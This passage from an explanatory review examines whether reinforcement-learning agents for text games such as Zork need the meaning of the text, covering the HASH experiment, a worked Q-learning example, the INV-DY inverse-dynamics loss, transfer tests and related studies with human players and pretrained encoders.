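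Yao and colleagues conclude that an agent needs the details of the text to tell observations apart. The HASH results support this, because hashing removes the meaning of the text but keeps the distinctions. On Deephome, the final score is 57 with the full text, 8.5 with only the name of the place, and 58 with codes. On Detective, it is 290 with the full text, 86.3 with only the name of the place, and 290 with codes. On these two games, therefore, the descriptions helped DRRN mostly by letting it recognize where it was and what had changed.

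MIN-OB was also meant to show how much an agent can get from the English commands, but this result is less clear because the paper lacks the natural baseline, an agent that picks at random from the valid-action list. Such an agent would also score points on some games, so the average of .12 can't be credited entirely to the meaning of the commands.

### The check with changing random seeds

A fixed random seed makes memorization easier. If the thief in Zork I always appears after the same commands, an agent can learn a winning sequence and repeat it without reacting to anything. Hausknecht and colleagues had not fixed the seed, which may partly explain why their DRRN scored lower on Zork I than the one in the 2021 experiment.

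To test whether the parity between DRRN and HASH depended on the fixed seed, Yao and colleagues reran every game with a seed that changed each episode. Both averaged a normalized score of around 17 percent. The losses came mainly from Dragon, Zork I and Zork III, where chance events affect play. The stronger agent of Tuyls and colleagues also did worse on Zork I with random variation, scoring 67 points compared with 103 without it.

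Changing the seed could have hurt HASH more than DRRN, because it sometimes changes how a game words the same observation, as well as making events unpredictable. DRRN's GRU encodes a slightly reworded description similarly to the original, whereas HASH assigns it a new code unrelated to anything the agent has learned. The equal averages suggest that such rewordings were too rare to matter much, or that DRRN gained little from the similarity.

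This check used only one run per game, and the paper gives no scores for individual games. If HASH had kept its 25-point lead on Pentari and matched DRRN on every other game, its average would have been 3 percentage points higher than DRRN's. It was not, so either the lead shrank or HASH scored lower than DRRN on other games. Both are consistent with the two agents being about equally good.

### What Yao and colleagues concluded

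In the abstract, Yao and colleagues write that an agent can achieve "high scores even in the complete absence of language semantics". In the workshop version, they wrote more modestly of "preserving similar scores", which fits the table better, since the higher of the two averages is a quarter of the possible points. They attribute the similar scores to DRRN's ability to use random vectors to identify observations and actions and then memorize the Q-values. They add that current agents trained on reward "might not exhibit human-like language understanding".

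The evidence is strong that DRRN doesn't need meaning to reach these scores, but weaker that a DRRN trained on English makes no use of resemblances between texts. HASH is a separate agent trained on different input, and two agents can reach the same score in different ways. The GRU version may well learn that two descriptions of the living room are related and use this when it chooses a command. Finding out whether it does would require testing it after training.

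The paper mostly criticizes how researchers test these agents. An agent trained and scored on the same game sees a limited set of texts, and the list of valid actions leaves few enough commands for it to memorize. Yao and colleagues call for rethinking this combination, preferring that agents either write their own commands or train on many games and be scored on games they have never played. They did not test whether either change would make an agent depend on meaning.

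The paper offers two hypotheses for why codes work as well as English. Fixed vectors may make Q-values easier to learn, and representing similar texts very differently may help when one added object changes what the player should do.

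## Why scores survive when text is replaced by codes

A hash code preserves only whether two texts are the same. An agent that plays the same game repeatedly needs little more than that, because it only has to recognize a situation it has met before, look up how well each command turned out there and pick the best one. A table of Q-values is enough for this, and it works equally well whether its rows are labeled with English sentences or random numbers.

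### A game with three rooms and a lamp

Take a small invented game with a hall, a pantry and a cellar. The player starts in the hall, and there is a lamp in the pantry. Going down to the cellar ends the game. A player who brings the lamp finds a treasure there and earns 10 points, but a grue eats a player without it, which costs 10 points. Before the end, the player can be in four situations:

| Observation | Code | Commands on the list, with codes |
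|---|---|---|
| Hall. You carry nothing. | 7f2 | east (e5), down (90) |
| Pantry. A lamp is here. You carry nothing. | 03c | take lamp (c7), west (1a) |
| Pantry. You carry a lamp. | b81 | west (1a) |
| Hall. You carry a lamp. | 4d9 | east (e5), down (90) |

The agent gets only the codes. It keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of observation and command, all starting at zero. After every command it moves the entry part of the way toward the target:

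Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount γ be 0.9. In the first episode, the agent happens to pick 90 in situation 7f2 and loses 10 points. The game is over, so there is no next value to add, and the entry moves from 0 to −5, halfway to −10. In the second episode, the agent tries e5, c7, 1a and 90 in turn and earns 10 points. Only the entry for the last command changes, from 0 to 5, because the other three commands lead to situations that still have a value of zero.

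Now let the agent repeat the successful commands. In the third episode, 1a in situation b81 leads to a situation with a value of 5. The target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the entry rises from 0 to 2.25. The value then spreads back by one command per episode:

| Observation and command | After 2 episodes | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | With unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7f2, 90 (hall, no lamp: down) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
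| 7f2, e5 (hall, no lamp: east) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 7.29 |
| 03c, c7 (pantry: take lamp) | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 8.1 |
| b81, 1a (pantry, with lamp: west) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.19 | 9 |
| 4d9, 90 (hall, with lamp: down) | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 10 |

After five episodes, the right command has the highest value in every situation. An agent with English sentences in its table instead of codes would have the same values if it made the same random choices. Both tables start at zero, the rewards come from the game, and each update takes the maximum over the same commands under different names, so every update gives the same number for both agents.

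The codes could cause errors only if two different texts received the same code. Python's hash values have 64 bits, so the chance of any such collision among 100,000 different texts is less than one in a billion.

A person reading the English version would probably take the lamp before going down into a dark cellar. The table agent has to lose a game to find out that it needs the lamp, whether it is given English sentences or codes, because it starts with no knowledge about lamps in either case.

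### How a network keeps the codes apart

HASH stores its values in the weights of a small network, and every update changes weights that all the texts share. The codes can still work almost like rows in a table because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Each number in a code is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the product of two such numbers has mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of two codes is the sum of *d* such products, so its standard deviation is √d. Each code has a length of about √d, so dividing by both lengths gives a cosine with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.09 when *d* is 128. Even among 1,000 texts (about half a million pairs), the two most similar codes would have a cosine of only about 0.4.

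Suppose each command has its own weight vector *w*, and its value after an observation with vector *x* is the inner product *w · x*. An update for *x* adds a multiple of *x* to *w*, which also changes the command's value after other observations. If another observation's vector *y* has the same length as *x*, the change at *y* is the change at *x* times the cosine of the angle between them.

In the lamp game, the two observations in the hall differ only in what the player carries. An encoder that gives similar texts similar vectors might give these two a cosine of 0.98. When the agent goes down without the lamp and the value of "down" falls to −5, the value of "down" with the lamp also falls, to −4.9. If "east" still has a value of 0, the softmax formula gives "down" with the lamp a probability of less than 1 percent, and the agent will hardly ever find the treasure. With a cosine of 0.09,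 the value of "down" with the lamp falls only to −0.45, and its probability is still 39 percent.

The agent also takes longer to separate the two values afterwards when the vectors are similar. If it trains equally on both observations, the error in the difference between their values shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 minus the cosine. That quantity is 0.02 for the similar vectors and roughly 1 for unrelated ones, so the similar pair needs about 50 times as many updates. This calculation treats the encoder as fixed, but DRRN's GRUs also learn and can move the two vectors apart, so the real slowdown is smaller and may disappear with training.

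The network also has to combine observations with commands. If it only added a score for the observation to a score for the command, it would rank the commands in the same order everywhere. In the lamp game, however, "down" has to rank below "east" without the lamp and above it with the lamp. The hidden layer can produce this change in order because it responds to combinations of codes. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which trains DRRN on ten Jericho games, lists a size of 128 for both the embeddings and the hidden layer. With three codes for the observation and one for the command, all of that length, the first layer would have about 65,000 adjustable weights, compared with the 3,000 values to be stored for an agent that regularly met 200 observations with 15 commands each.

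### Two hypotheses about an advantage for codes

Codes could even work better than a trained encoder if either of Yao and colleagues' two hypotheses is right. The first is that fixed vectors make Q-learning easier. In the ordinary DRRN, the encoders change with every update, so the last part of the network learns from shifting inputs. The second is that similar texts sometimes need very different values, as in the hall with and without the lamp.

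Both are hypotheses, and the 2021 experiment can't separate them because HASH vectors are fixed and are also unrelated for similar texts. Testing a GRU with fixed random weights would help separate them. Its vectors would be as stable as hash codes, but similar texts would still tend to get similar vectors, so any difference between its scores and HASH's would point to the second hypothesis.

Experiments on simple control tasks provide some support for the second explanation. Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks to drive an underpowered car up a hill and to swing a gymnast-like figure above a bar. The input in these tasks is two or four numbers, and a network tends to assign similar values to nearby inputs even where the correct values jump. Ghiassian's team divided each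 number's range into bins, or laid several overlapping grids over the inputs, and gave the network long lists of zeros and ones that recorded which bins or grid cells the input fell into. Across five learning systems, this never reduced performance and in many cases made learning much faster.

The raw numbers are as stable as the binned ones, so stability cannot explain that gain. But binning is much milder than hashing. Two inputs in the same bin look identical to the network, and with overlapping grids two nearby inputs share most of their cells, so the network can apply what it learns about one input to others close to it. With HASH, the network cannot carry over what it learns from one wording of a passage to another.

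The scores may also be equal because DRRN's trained encoder ends up behaving like a lookup table. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained with temporal-difference methods, the family that includes DRRN's loss, make updates "similar to those of a lookup table". If this applies to DRRN's GRUs, the agent with English text may treat its observations much as HASH treats its codes. A lookup table has no values for observations it has not seen, however. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), networks in which training on one state has no effect on others "will not extrapolate at all".

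HASH may not have much of an advantage over DRRN to explain. Without Pentari, their average scores are nearly the same, and codes that contain the information the agent needs are enough to explain equal scores.

### What happens with one code for the whole situation

HASH joins separate codes for the reply, the inventory and the description of the place, so two situations that differ only in the inventory share two thirds of their vector and have a cosine similarity of about 0.67. The real HASH agent therefore has fairly similar vectors for the hall with the lamp and the hall without it, which somewhat weakens the second hypothesis.

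Gu and colleagues tested how much these shared parts matter. They built an agent that combined DRRN's text encoders with a code for the game's true internal state, which Jericho can supply. They then removed all the GRUs, leaving only the state code to identify the situation. The average normalized score on six games fell from .37 to .22. On Zork I the score fell from 53.6 points to 6.25, and on Inhumane from 24.1 to 1.1. HASH scored 35.5 and 21.9 on these two games and averaged .34 over the six.

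The agent with the single code had, if anything, better information about where it was, because the state code also separates situations that look alike. This may be why it scored 1.02 points on Zork III, where HASH scored 0.4. But it had to learn about each situation separately. Opening a window, for example, produced a new code that had nothing in common with the previous one. If an agent meets 10 places and 20 different inventories, separate codes for places and inventories give it 30 codes to learn about, while a single code for each combination gives it 200.

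Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as confirmation that meaning matters, since text encoders let an agent carry values over between similar states. HASH's score weakens that interpretation, because HASH also lacks a text encoder yet reaches most of the score of an agent that has one on these games. A good part of the drop must therefore come from losing the overlap between situations, which an agent can use without knowing any words. The results also qualify the table argument. A code for each situation is enough in principle, but within 100,000 steps an agent may not visit each situation often enough to learn its values.

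### What the experiment needs for codes to work

The agent is trained and scored on the same game. The five useful entries in the lamp game's table would not help in a game with different rooms, and DRRN does badly when the layout changes every episode.

The game also has to repeat its texts word for word. If the lamp game printed the number of moves so far, the hall would have a new code on almost every visit, and the agent would have to learn what to do there from scratch each time. A GRU could learn to ignore the number. The Jericho games in the 2021 experiment vary their wording only occasionally, so HASH seldom had this problem, even when the random seed changed.

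The agent also needs a short list of commands to choose from. Zork I's templates allow about 115 million commands, so trying each one once in a single room would take more than 1,000 times the 100,000 steps HASH had in total. With a list of ten, the agent can try every command in ten visits to that room.

Finally, the agent has to find rewards by trial and error, since it has no other way to tell a promising command from a pointless one. In the playthrough that Gu and colleagues print, the first 10 points in Zork I come after "north", "east", "open window" and "west". If the list had five commands each time, an agent choosing at random would take this route straight from the start about once in 625 episodes, and it could also find the points later in an episode. In the game solutions measured by Hausknecht and colleagues, the gap between rewards averages 2 steps for Detective, where HASH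 earned 81 percent of the points, and 39 for Zork III, where it earned 6 percent. But frequent rewards are not enough. Ludicorp averages a reward every 4 steps, but its full solution takes 364 steps, and HASH earned only 10 percent of its points.

### What the valid-action list gives away

The valid-action list leaves the agent few choices and also contains information about the game. Jericho can take the object names for its templates from the nouns in the text or from the game's internal record, which includes objects the text hasn't mentioned. This is presumably how "take off watch" got on the list in the Microsoft Research example. Yao and colleagues give the example of "unlock box", which reveals that there is a locked box.

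Hashing leaves this information in place. In the lamp game, the code c7 appears on the list only when the lamp is within reach. An agent could learn that c7 is valuable wherever it appears, without knowing that c7 has anything to do with lamps. It would then pick up the lamp even if the observation never mentioned it.

Because of the list, the agents also skip work that a human player does by reading. When the text reveals a trap door, the human has to think of opening it and find words that the game accepts. DRRN gets "open trap" as an option, and HASH gets its code. Since every option on the list has some effect, neither agent has to learn that some commands make no sense. They only have to learn which options earn points, and they can learn that from the reward alone.

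### A language model in place of the list

A year before the final version of the hashing paper appeared, Yao and colleagues tried to do without the list. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, they trained a language model called CALM (Contextual Action Language Model) to propose commands. They started with GPT-2, which had already learned from general web text, and trained it further on 426 transcripts of people playing text games together. The transcripts covered 590 games, but none of the 28 they used to test the agent.

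At each step, CALM received the last two observations and the command between them, then proposed 30 commands. A separate program, trained to recognize failed commands from the game's replies, removed those it classified as useless. DRRN then chose from the rest and learned from the reward as before.

| Game | DRRN with CALM's commands | DRRN with the valid-action list | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
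| Detective | 289.7 | 197.8 | 360 |
| Inhumane | 25.7 | 0.7 | 90 |
| Zork I | 30.4 | 32.6 | 350 |
| Library | 9.0 | 17.0 | 30 |
| Pentari | 0 | 27.2 | 70 |
| Average over 28 games | 9.4% | 13.0% | |

Without the list, the agent lost more than a quarter of its average score and scored nothing on Pentari, the game on which HASH had its largest lead over DRRN. But it beat both DRRN and KG-A2C, another agent that relies on the list, on 8 of the 28 games. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM leaves out commands that work but that no person would try, such as "throw egg at sword". Part of the lead is due to a weak baseline, though. The DRRN they trained with the list for the hashing experiment scored 290 on Detective and 21.1 on Inhumane, close to the results with CALM.

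Knowledge of English clearly helps this agent. When Yao and colleagues trained the same model on the transcripts without first training it on web text, the average score fell from 9.4 to 6.8 percent. GPT-2 without the transcripts failed to produce commands that the games could parse. If CALM received hashed observations, it could not infer a command such as "open trap" from a code such as 0x103b.

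Much of the score still depends on learning from reward, since an agent that picked at random from CALM's commands averaged only 1.8 percent. CALM has to read the text, but DRRN does not. An agent could let CALM propose commands from the English text and then choose among them by their hash codes. If this agent scored well, it would mean that the agent needs meaning to propose commands but not to choose between them.

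The same divide remains in the more recent *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025), where the agents trained by reinforcement learning choose from commands the game engine supplies, while the language models write their own.

### Would people find a hashed game unplayable?

Yao and colleagues write that replacing the text with codes would probably make the games "unplayable for people". They didn't test this, and Microsoft Research's blog post says only that it would be a significant challenge.

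The closest experiment used pictures instead of text. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and angry pink creatures. They then changed how things looked without changing the rules or the layout. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

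| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

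With plain blocks, players could no longer tell a key from a spike by sight. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with the blocks only 42 of the 120 did. But two enemies still looked alike, so players could apply what they learned from one to the other. The version in which platforms and ladders all look different removes that help, which makes it more like hashing, and people took longer on it than on the version with plain blocks.

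The version with every cue hidden comes closest to HASH. People took 11 times as long as in the original, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The game could still be solved, but many players commented that they could do it only by memorizing the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty because it excludes people who quit. But these players kept some help that a hashed text game would remove, since things still fell downward and the left arrow key still moved the character left.

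Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning agent on a simpler pair of games, one with ordinary graphics and one without recognizable objects. People needed about 3,000 key presses for the first and 6,500 for the second. The agent, which got extra reward for exploring, needed about 4 million for either. Losing the meaning of the pictures roughly doubled the key presses people needed but made no noticeable difference to the agent, much as HASH and DRRN scored about the same. Even in the harder game, the agent needed about 600 times as many key presses as people did.

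The agent did need nearly twice as many interactions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image and so treats similar-looking things similarly. A GRU also gives similar texts similar vectors. DRRN didn't lose points even though hashing removes that similarity, perhaps because the opening of a text game has few situations and the agent visits each of them many times.

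Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, and rewards were hidden in the empty space between them. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The Gostak

Carl Muckenhoupt's 2001 text game The Gostak makes its players work without familiar words, because almost all of its nouns, verbs and adjectives are invented. The title comes from "The gostak distims the doshes", a sentence linguists use to show how much grammar conveys by itself. A reader can tell that a gostak is a thing, that distimming is something it does, and that there is more than one dosh.

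*The Gostak* keeps English grammar and small words, which help players work out its invented words. The *50 Years of Text Games* article on the game describes how players build a dictionary from its replies. A player who types "degomb" gets the answer "But you aren't in anything currently", and can guess that the verb means to leave. Players can also use parts of words. Since "tunk" and "distunk" look like opposites, a player who meets something "lelloed", which seems to mean closed, may try to "dislello" it.

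Players can even use what they know about the world. One object contains so much "koldgeon" that nobody can look at it for more than a moment. A player who concludes that koldgeon is brightness can carry the object into a place where they couldn't see before, and the game then describes the room. The object works like the lantern in Zork I. Someone who has solved that puzzle can solve this one without recognizing any of the nouns, because they can identify the object from how the words relate to each other.

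People managed to play *The Gostak*, though many didn't want to. IFWiki lists a typical playing time of 2 hours and 10 minutes. The game came 21st out of 51 in the 2001 Interactive Fiction Competition, where most judges admitted that they hadn't really tried it, according to *50 Years of Text Games*. It later won an award for best individual puzzle, which was the language itself. The game is a favorable case because Muckenhoupt designed it so that people could learn the words, and nearly every verb in the text works as a command.

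These aids would also disappear in a hashed Zork I. The codes for "open trap" and "open case" have no part in common, and a reply such as 0x103b contains no grammar. A patient person with the valid-action list could still make progress by writing down which code earned points after which other code. DRRN learns the same way, and it needs hundreds of episodes even when the text is in English.

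## An extra training loss and a transfer test between two Zork games

HASH never receives English, so its scores can't measure what DRRN's own encoders learn from English text. To study that, Yao and colleagues, in the same 2021 paper, gave DRRN an extra training task meant to keep more of the text in its vectors, then moved the encoders trained on Zork I to Zork III.

The extra task is meant to address a possible weakness in DRRN's ordinary training, where the temporal-difference loss depends only on whether the Q-values are right. An encoder could give two unrelated passages the same vector because both are worth 20 points, or drop a detail that has never affected the score, without raising the loss. The vectors might then fit the rewards of one game but lose most of the text's meaning.

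### Working out the command from its result

In this task, called inverse dynamics, the agent works backwards from a change in the world to the action that caused it. Microsoft Research gives an example in which the player stands at the foot of a tall tree in one observation and sits on a large branch, feet dangling, in the next. A reader can guess that the command in between was "climb tree".

The agent with this task is called INV-DY. Its observation encoder f_o turns both observations into vectors. A small network, g_inv, takes the two vectors joined end to end and predicts a vector for the command. A GRU decoder then starts from the predicted vector and spells out the command one token at a time. (In the blog post's simpler account, the agent picks the command from the valid-action list.) The loss is

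L_inv = −log p(a | g_inv(f_o(o), f_o(o′)))

Here *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to the command the agent used. If the decoder gives "climb" a probability of 0.5 and then "tree" a probability of 0.8, the whole command has a probability of 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting f_o along with the other parts, so f_o has to keep the words that show what the agent did.

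A similar loss applies to the command encoder f_a. The decoder has to recover each command from that command's own vector:

L_dec = −log p(a | f_a(a))

It would be simpler to skip the spelling and compare the predicted vector with f_a(a) directly. But Yao and colleagues point out that this would make the vectors collapse together, since the encoders could remove all error by giving every text the same vector. The agent therefore trains on the sum

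L = L_TD + λ₁ L_inv + λ₂ L_dec

where L_TD is the ordinary temporal-difference loss and both weights are 1.

INV-DY also adds L_inv to the game's reward as a bonus, which draws the agent toward places where it can't yet work out which command it gave. The bonus can be large. If the decoder starts with equal probabilities for all 8,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a two-token command has a loss of about 18, while getting into the kitchen in Zork I earns 10 points. The bonus for familiar steps shrinks as the decoder improves.

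The idea comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to video games. There, the inverse task only shaped the vectors, and the bonus measured how badly the agent predicted the consequences of its actions. Using the inverse error itself as the bonus causes a problem when several actions have the same outcome. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that inverse dynamics assumes a nearly unique action between two states and becomes unreliable in such cases. For example, "turn on lantern" and "turn on brass" both light the lamp. If the agent uses both equally often, no decoder can bring the average loss below 0.69, so lighting the lamp will always earn a small bonus.

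The task also covers only part of what a reader would take in. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves that vectors trained only for inverse prediction can leave out things the agent doesn't control, even when the reward depends on them. The thief in Zork I might be one of these. INV-DY has some protection because it also trains on the temporal-difference loss.

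### Higher peaks but similar averages

| | DRRN | HASH | INV-DY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalized final score | .21 | .25 | .23 |
| Same, without Pentari | .20 | .20 | .21 |
| Average normalized highest score | .38 | .39 | .40 |
| Zork I, final score | 39.4 | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| Zork I, highest score (average of three runs) | 53 | 50 | 87 |

INV-DY's final score was higher than DRRN's on seven of the twelve games and lower only on Inhumane. Most of the differences are tiny, and Pentari and Dragon account for 90 percent of the gap between the two averages. When Yao and colleagues changed the random seed every episode, INV-DY and the other two all averaged around 17 percent.

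The agent's best episodes on Zork I scored 54, 94 and 113 points in its three runs, while no run of any other agent got past 55. According to Microsoft Research, the agent found its way through a maze of identical passages, where it picked up a coin for 10 points, and then went through the Cyclops Room to the Treasure Room for another 25. Its final score was only 43.1, so it did not learn to do this reliably.

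INV-DY differs from DRRN in its exploration as well as in its vectors, so these episodes don't necessarily show a better grasp of the text. A bonus for unfamiliar commands in unfamiliar places could lead an agent through the maze even if it understood none of the words. For example, in a playthrough that Gu and colleagues print, another agent trained with the inverse-dynamics loss gets past the cyclops by typing the name of Odysseus. The agent only has to try an odd entry on the valid-action list, whereas a person has to think of the name, perhaps by remembering Homer.

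The two effects could have been separated quite easily. The paper's code, *blindfold textgame* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021), has three separate settings for the INV-DY agent, but the paper gives scores only for all three combined. HASH with an exploration bonus would have been another useful control. If that agent had also reached the Treasure Room, the text would have contributed little to that result.

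### From Zork I to Zork III

For the transfer test, Yao and colleagues froze each agent's encoders after training on Zork I. They then retrained only the network that computes Q-values, for 10,000 steps on Zork III, a tenth of the usual training. They consider Zork I and Zork III the two most similar games in Jericho.

| Encoder | Score on Zork III, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| INV-DY, from Zork I | about 1 |
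| HASH | about 0.3 |
| DRRN, from Zork I | lower than HASH |
| Best agent trained only on Zork III, for 100,000 steps | about 0.4 |

HASH serves as the baseline because its codes contain nothing learned from Zork I. Moving them to another game is the same as starting over. An encoder that has learned something general about text should do better than HASH, but DRRN's did worse.

The transfer test gives more direct evidence about DRRN's own vectors than the hashing scores do, because the new Q-network can use only the frozen vectors. If they had captured, for example, what it means for a door to be open or an object to be within reach, the new network could have used that in Zork III.

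Yao and colleagues suggest that DRRN's encoders had overfitted to the rewards of Zork I. That would explain how learned vectors could be worse than random ones, since two passages that need different commands in Zork III might differ only in details that never mattered in Zork I. There are other possible reasons. Training never updated the vectors of words that occur only in Zork III. A GRU also tends to give similar texts similar vectors, even before any training, which may have slowed the new network. A frozen GRU with random weights would have been a good control. If it had scored as low as DRRN, training on Zork I would not be the cause.

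The result for INV-DY is more encouraging, because its frozen encoder from Zork I beat the 0.4 average of an INV-DY agent trained directly on Zork III for ten times as long. Fixed vectors can't explain this, since HASH's vectors are fixed too. However, Yao and colleagues don't say whether the exploration bonus stayed on during retraining. If it did, part of the gain may again come from exploring more.

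*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) found a similar pattern in video games, using agents that learned from curiosity alone. Fixed random features worked well in the games the agents trained on, but features learned through inverse dynamics appeared to generalize better in Super Mario Bros.

The scores on Zork III are too low to support much more than this. Hausknecht and colleagues report 0.2 points for their random agent and 1.8 for NAIL, a program with hand-written rules that plays the game once without training on it. The agent with INV-DY's transferred encoder scores between the two. The gap between HASH and DRRN is at most about 0.3 points, or three extra points in ten episodes.

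Agents also tend to do badly on Zork III because they mostly fail to repeat their own successes, a problem unrelated to reading. In the main experiment, DRRN and HASH both found episodes worth 4 points or more but averaged only 0.4. Tuyls and colleagues tested an agent that imitates its own best episodes and then picks commands at random, and it averaged 3.7. A rise from 0.3 to 1 may therefore mean that INV-DY repeated one early success a little more often.

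Zork I and Zork III are also an easy pair for transfer, since they are from the same series and have a similar style. The test is fair evidence that DRRN's vectors from Zork I were of little use elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out that similarities between texts helped DRRN within Zork I. One pair of games is weak evidence that INV-DY's vectors work in general.

### Plots of seen and unseen states

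The t-SNE plots by Yao and colleagues cover 200 situations from a complete solution of Zork I. The first 30 come from the opening, up to a score of 45, which was familiar to the agents. The last 170 come from the part between 157 and 350 points, which no agent had reached. The plots leave out the 150 situations in between because some agents might have seen them and others not.

In DRRN's plot, the unseen situations lie apart from the seen ones, which Yao and colleagues read as more overfitting. In INV-DY's plot, the two groups mix, which they take as a sign that the encoder captures shared meaning in unseen text.

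But late situations in Zork I take place in different rooms from early ones, and the player carries different things, so an encoder that represented the text faithfully might also separate them. Mixing the two groups isn't always a good sign either, because an encoder that had lost most of the text would do the same. The living room, which Yao and colleagues circle in the plots, is a better test because its description stays much the same. However, an encoder only needs to give similar wording similar vectors to keep the living-room situations together, as both GRU agents do.

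t-SNE itself also has problems. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that the same plot, with perfectly separated clusters, can come from data whose clusters are far apart or barely separated. In one demonstration, they changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by carefully chosen amounts of around 1 percent or less, and different choices gave strikingly different plots. DRRN's plot therefore can't show how far apart its seen and unseen situations are.

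The HASH plot is even harder to interpret, because random codes are almost equally far apart. Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that, for large sets of random points in many dimensions, the best arrangement by t-SNE's own measure puts nearly all the points in one tiny spot. The positions in such a plot therefore carry little information. Distances between the original vectors are easy to compute and would have been better evidence for all three agents.

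### Later agents that kept the loss

Tuyls and colleagues used INV-DY for the exploration half of their agent. They also reran DRRN and INV-DY on the same twelve games, using a newer version of Jericho and adding some missing commands.

| | DRRN | INV-DY |
|---|---|---|
| Average normalized final score | 29.5% | 28.4% |
| Average normalized highest score | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Zork I, final score | 40.3 | 44.1 |
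| Zork I, highest score | 55 | 105 |

INV-DY again reached higher peak scores on Zork I, as one would expect from an exploration bonus, but its lead in average final score disappeared. Pentari had accounted for more than half of that lead in 2021. In the version without added commands, DRRN now scored 43.4 there and INV-DY 29.8. The 2021 gap on Pentari was probably luck, and DRRN's low score of 26.5 seems to have been luck too.

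When Tuyls and colleagues replaced INV-DY in their own agent with random choices, the agent's average fell from 56.3 to 49.2 percent, and its score on Zork I fell from 103 to 34. The effect is large, but the replacement removed the learned Q-values and the bonus as well as the training loss. Tuyls and colleagues had also tuned the size of the bonus for each game.

Gu and colleagues kept the loss in their extended DRRN and found that removing it lowered the score on Zork I, the only game on which they tested this. They take the drop as confirmation that the agent needs vectors with meaning.

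The cleanest test of the inverse-dynamics loss without a bonus is in *EnvRL*, where Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small pretrained language model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The model learned from the task reward, inverse dynamics and predicting the next observation. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, its success rate fell from 77.4 to 73.5 percent on ALFWorld and from 67.0 to 64.5 percent on WebShop. With a stronger training method, the drops were 2.5 and 2.8 points. Each drop is about as large as the spread between training runs or smaller, but the success rate fell in all four comparisons.

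Wang and colleagues think the loss mattered less than next-observation prediction on ALFWorld because the observations there more or less reveal the action. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) reports a similar problem for agents that operate computer screens: inverse dynamics did poorly as a training task, partly because it was too easy. Zork I's replies often reveal the action too. After "open window", the game replies that the player has opened the window, so a decoder can get the command right by copying two words.

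## Rewording the game after training: hashed, fine-tuned and frozen encoders

DRRN's encoders learned only from the rewards of a single game, and those trained on Zork I were of little use in Zork III. An agent that instead uses a pretrained language model as its encoder starts with word similarities learned from ordinary text, such as the one between "cap" and "hat". Gruppi and colleagues tested how much this helps with unfamiliar wording, and what happens when training on the game's reward also changes the model.

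They used one agent, built much like DRRN, and swapped its encoder. The hash encoder works like the one in the 2021 experiment. Another encoder feeds a GRU with word vectors from GloVe, a published set in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The others are transformer language models, chiefly ALBERT and RoBERTa, whose vector for a word also depends on the sentence around it.

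Each transformer has a frozen and a fine-tuned version. In the frozen version, training changes only the network that computes the Q-values. In the fine-tuned version, the temporal-difference loss also updates the language model's weights, which Gruppi and colleagues describe as the usual practice for text-game agents.

### A house full of misplaced objects

The experiments use Zork I, a few other Jericho games and TextWorld Commonsense (TWC), a set of small games about tidying a house. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues designed TWC to test whether agents know where household things belong (*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, 2020). In one game, the player stands in a corridor with a pair of climbing shoes, a brown cap and a white cap on the floor. The furniture is a shoe cabinet, an umbrella stand, a coat hanger, a hat rack and a key holder. The player earns one point for putting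 each object in its proper place and nothing for picking it up, so a perfect game takes six commands and earns three points.

The game never states where anything belongs. Ten people checked the intended places and found them sensible in 669 of 700 judgments. Adjectives can matter too. In another game, dirty gray underpants have to go into the washing machine, and putting them in the clothes drier next to it earns nothing.

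Easy games have one object, medium games two or three, and hard games six or seven, sometimes spread over two rooms. IBM's *TextWorld Commonsense (TWC)* repository contains 45 games. Each level has five for training and five for each of two tests. The first test uses the same objects as the training games, and the second uses objects from the one-third that Murugesan and colleagues kept out of training.

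Jansen and Côté (2022), in *TextWorldExpress*, point out that an agent can't learn from the training games alone where the held-out objects belong, and needs outside knowledge to do well. This is mostly right, but adjectives can help. In one hard game, a wet white jumper and a wet azure skirt both belong on the clothesline. An agent that has learned to hang up wet things could do the same with a wet towel it has never seen, without outside knowledge, but a hash encoder prevents this.

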